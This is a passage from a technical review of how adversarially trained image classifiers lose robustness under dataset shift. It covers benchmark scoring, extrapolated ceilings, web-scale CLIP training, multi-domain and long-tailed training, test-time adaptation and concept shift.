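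The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts: 15 artificial corruptions, four natural shifts for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The natural shifts include rebuilt test sets, artistic renditions and household objects in unusual positions. Each model faces the 19 shifts that apply to it, and the score under dataset shift is an average of averages:

1. Apply each of the 15 corruptions at five strengths and average the model's accuracy over the 75 resulting test sets.
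2. Average its accuracy over the four natural test sets.
3. Average these two numbers.

Each natural test set therefore counts for an eighth of the score and each type of corruption for a thirtieth. To measure robust accuracy, the team computed new perturbations of the shifted images, using the same limit as in the model's training. They chose a fast attack whose results on unshifted data differed by an average of 0.16 points from those of AutoAttack, a standard but much slower test.

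A separate score measures robustness on unshifted images to six attacks that the models were not trained against. One allows larger pixel changes, one uses a different norm, and the other four recolour, warp or otherwise alter the image in ways that a pixel limit does not describe. The overall ranking is based on the average of this score and the dataset shift score.

### How much robustness the models lost

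The CIFAR-10 model with the highest robust accuracy on unshifted images is a typical case. Under dataset shift, its clean accuracy falls from 93.25% to 76.04%, a relative drop of 18%, and its robust accuracy falls from 70.76% to 44.49%, a relative drop of 37%.

Part of the loss in robust accuracy follows from the loss in clean accuracy, because an image that the model misclassifies cannot count as robust. Before the shift, 76% of the images it classified correctly also withstood the attack. If that share had stayed the same, robust accuracy would have fallen only to 57.7%. It fell a further 13 points, about half the total loss, because the images the model still classified correctly had become easier to attack.

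Under dataset shift, the models' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by an average of 18 points when the attacker's change to each pixel was limited, and by 20 points when the Euclidean length of the whole change was limited. On ImageNet, the average drop was 27 points. In the CIFAR-10 tests with the per-pixel limit, robust accuracy fell 30 points under fog and 32 under low contrast. This fits the Gaussian example, since both corruptions shrink the differences between images while the attacker's limit stays the same.

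Li and colleagues write that the more robust a model is, the more its robustness degrades. That is true in percentage points but doubtful in relative terms. The best model on their list lost 26 points, or 37% of its robustness, while one of the weaker models fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, a loss of only 18 points but 42% of its robustness.

CARD-Deck, a model trained to cope with corruptions, shows that accuracy under shift and robustness to attack are separate properties. Its clean accuracy under shift is 83.5%, more than seven points above the most robust model's, but its robust accuracy is only 1.0% before the shift and 0.5% after it. Training on varied images prepares a model for typical changes. An attacker looks for the worst change near each image, which can fool even a model that classifies nearly all the typical ones correctly.

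Hardening a model against perturbations can also make it less accurate under dataset shift. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP hardened this way does worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because standard networks misclassify them.

### The line, its ceiling and its exceptions

When ordinary models' accuracy after a shift is plotted against their accuracy before it, the points often lie close to a line. Miller and colleagues pointed out that adversarial perturbations do not fit this pattern, because ordinary models have little or no robustness however accurate they are. But among adversarially trained models, robust accuracy before a dataset shift predicts robust accuracy after it. Li and colleagues found an R² above 0.9 for most shifts. *RobustBench* (2020) had reported a similar correlation for a few dozen models and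 three variants of CIFAR-10.

The linear relationship between clean accuracy before and after a shift does not imply a similar relationship for robust accuracy, because adversarial training often raises robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy before the shift hardly predicted robust accuracy after it.

Li and colleagues extended each line to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on unshifted data. They predict that its robust accuracy under dataset shift would be 66% on CIFAR-10 with the pixel limit, 71% on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean limit, and 43% on ImageNet. For fog on ImageNet, a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on ordinary images brings a gain of only about one point on foggy images.

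These ceilings are extrapolations. No ImageNet model in the study had a robust accuracy above 60%, so there are no data for the last 40 points of that line. The line also fits less well for noise, fog, contrast, artistic renditions and ImageNet-A, and on CIFAR-10 the fit for several of these got worse when the team removed the weaker models. The best models matter most for estimating a ceiling, and they tend to deviate from the line.

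Some models lose far more robustness than average under dataset shift. One published model lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, when the average loss was nine. Three other implementations of the same method did not, so the method alone does not explain the drop. Models that combined adversarial training with AutoAugment also consistently showed large drops under noise, although Yin and colleagues had found that AutoAugment on its own improved clean accuracy on corrupted images.

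Others are above the line, mainly on unforeseen attacks, where three training methods exceed the predicted robustness by 9 to 16 points. Under dataset shift, few techniques exceed it by much. A method that combined several attacks with a technique for handling new domains had lower robust accuracy under shift (26.2%) than plain adversarial training (30.2%).

A correlation across models is good evidence for choosing between similar models, since the one with higher robust accuracy on unshifted data will usually also have higher robust accuracy under shift. It does not mean that either model is robust enough after the shift. It also cannot prove that improving a model's robust accuracy on unshifted data will improve it under shift, because models differ in many ways at once. Better evidence comes from changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. When researchers trained the same network with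 added synthetic images, robust accuracy rose from 57.2% to 66.2% on unshifted data and from 35.9% to 42.8% under shift.

### Adversarial training on web-scale data

The results for ImageNet may be different with a newer model. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, against perturbations from the start, using images and captions from the web. Earlier methods such as TeCoA adversarially fine-tuned an already trained CLIP model on ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy against perturbations of at most 4/255 per pixel.

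| Test images | ΔCLIP | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60.0% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet-V2 (rebuilt test set) | 49.4% | 30.6% |
| ImageNet-A (often misclassified photographs) | 21.6% | 3.0% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 81.5% | 41.9% |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions) | 42.9% | 13.1% |
| Average of the four shifted sets | 48.9% | 22.2% |

ΔCLIP keeps about four fifths of its robust accuracy on the shifted sets and TeCoA keeps about half, though ΔCLIP is also the larger network. ΔCLIP's average of 48.9% is above the predicted ceiling of 43%, but the ceiling includes corruptions, which the average leaves out, and the two studies used different attacks.

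ΔCLIP's web data may include many drawings and sculptures, which would explain why it does better on artistic renditions than on ImageNet itself. If so, the renditions are hardly a shift for ΔCLIP. The result suggests that broad adversarial pretraining can extend robustness to more kinds of image, but it does not show that the robustness would hold under a shift the web data do not cover.

The same comparison is a reason to test robust models on shifted data. TeCoA's fine-tuning left clean accuracy on ImageNet almost unchanged (74.9%, against 75.5% for ordinary CLIP) but lowered it on ImageNet-A from 70.8% to 19.8%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet may have caused some of that loss even without adversarial perturbations.

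### Training on several domains

OODRobustBench tests models trained on one source of images. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained models on several sources and tested them on a new one. They started with networks pretrained on ImageNet, then trained them on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, with perturbations limited to 2/255.

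| Data set | What is new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style of picture | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% |
| OfficeHome | Style of picture | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita | Camera location | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% |

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains, and four of the five networks did keep far more robustness there than ordinary training gives, which is close to zero. But robust accuracy fell by a larger share than clean accuracy on every data set, and almost none remained at the new camera locations. At the new hospital, clean accuracy fell by only four points while robust accuracy fell by 22, so a hospital that checked only clean accuracy would miss the larger loss.

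A second training method, TRADES, gave higher robust accuracy on both the training domains and the new domain in all five cases, in line with the OODRobustBench trend. Robust training still lowered clean accuracy on new domains, where the networks in the table scored 2 to 17 points below ordinarily trained ones.

The team also measured certified robustness, a guarantee that no change to the input within some radius alters the predicted label. The classifier takes a vote over many copies of the input with random noise added, and the radius grows with the winning label's share of the vote. The guarantee holds for an input from any distribution, but a shift can make the votes closer and the radii smaller. On PACS, the average radius for pixel changes shrank by only about 6% on images in a new style.

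The new domain's visual similarity to the training domains did not predict how much robustness carried over. Photographs were the least similar of the four PACS styles by the study's measure, yet certified robustness held up best on them. This may reflect the similarity measure more than robustness itself, because the measure compared photographs only with the other three styles and ignored the ImageNet photographs the networks had already learned from.

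### Rare classes

Most of the evidence on prior probability shift comes from long-tailed training sets, in which a few classes supply most of the examples. Researchers train on such a set and often give every class equal weight in the score, as if the classes were equally common in deployment. They commonly use *CIFAR-100-LT*, a version of CIFAR-100 with examples removed.

*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that adversarial training harms rare classes more than ordinary training does. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how common classes dominate the training loss and how the search for the worst perturbation may amplify that bias. Its method regularly checks which classes the model mistakes for which others under attack, then gives more weight to the vulnerable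 classes and widens the margins at the boundaries that fail most. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the perturbations during training. Both 2026 papers report better robustness on long-tailed data.

If rare classes have much lower robust recall, robust accuracy will fall quickly when those classes become common in deployment, as in the screening example. Overall robust accuracy on the training mix can hide this, so *TAET* (2025) evaluates balanced robustness, the average over classes. However, these experiments cannot separate the effect of changing class frequencies from the effect of having few training examples. A class with few training images would probably have low robust recall even if it stayed rare in deployment.

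### Adapting to the new data

Unlabelled deployment inputs can help make a model robust to attacks in deployment. *DART* (2024) extends the bound of Ben-David and colleagues to attacked inputs. The new bound on robust loss in deployment depends on three quantities: the loss on training data, the difference between the training inputs and the worst-case perturbed deployment inputs, and the loss of the best single classifier for both. A training method based on this bound improved robust accuracy on all four benchmarks, with an average relative gain of more than 5.5% across 20 pairs of digit collections. *TAROT* (Yang, Lee and Kim, 2025) derives another bound and reports gains that extend to domains absent from training. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) presents a method that first adapts a model to clean deployment data and then makes it robust.

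As with the original bound, nobody can check the third quantity in the *DART* bound without deployment labels.

Adapting to incoming data can also make a model vulnerable, because anyone who supplies that data gains some influence over the model. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) accepts that the risk is real but argues that earlier tests may have exaggerated it by assuming attackers know more than they usually would.

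Adaptation alone does not provide robustness either. *REPLICANT* (2026) studied malware detectors over three years and found that keeping up with new samples and resisting evasion were largely independent, so detectors needed continual training for both. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found that a defence against one type of attack did not carry over to another. They also found that making the older training data adversarial helped in one setting and did more harm than good in the other.

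### The missing tests of concept shift

Most of this evidence concerns corruptions, new image sources and new class frequencies, and little of it isolates pure covariate shift. The corrupted images, like the blurred photographs of cats and dogs, count as concept shift under the 2012 definition if the object determines the picture. Researchers have hardly tested the other form of concept shift, in which the same input gets a different label. Li, Akil and Bertino call the change in their malware data "concept drift", but much of it consists of new malware families, which are new inputs.

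By the definition of stability, if P(x) is fixed, a change in P(y|x) leaves every stable input stable. In the 2012 example where a threshold becomes a band, with ε = 0.5, 98.3% of inputs are stable before and after the change. Clean accuracy falls from 99.5% to 50%, and robust accuracy from about 98% to 49%. Attacks are hardly any more effective than before, but the classifier now mislabels half the inputs, and those wrong labels are as stable as the correct ones.

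New labels would not restore both clean and robust accuracy. The best new rule for clean inputs reaches 85.7% accuracy on them, but its boundaries run through the middle of the two clusters, so many inputs lie within 0.5 of a boundary. Its robust accuracy is about 47%, slightly lower than the outdated rule's. Concept shift can therefore make it impossible to reach a level of robustness that was once easy to reach. The limit ε may also need rethinking, because a change of 0.5 can now alter the correct label. It is unknown how often this happens with real data. Tabular data would be a natural place to look, since conditional shift is common there, but the large robustness benchmarks consist of images.
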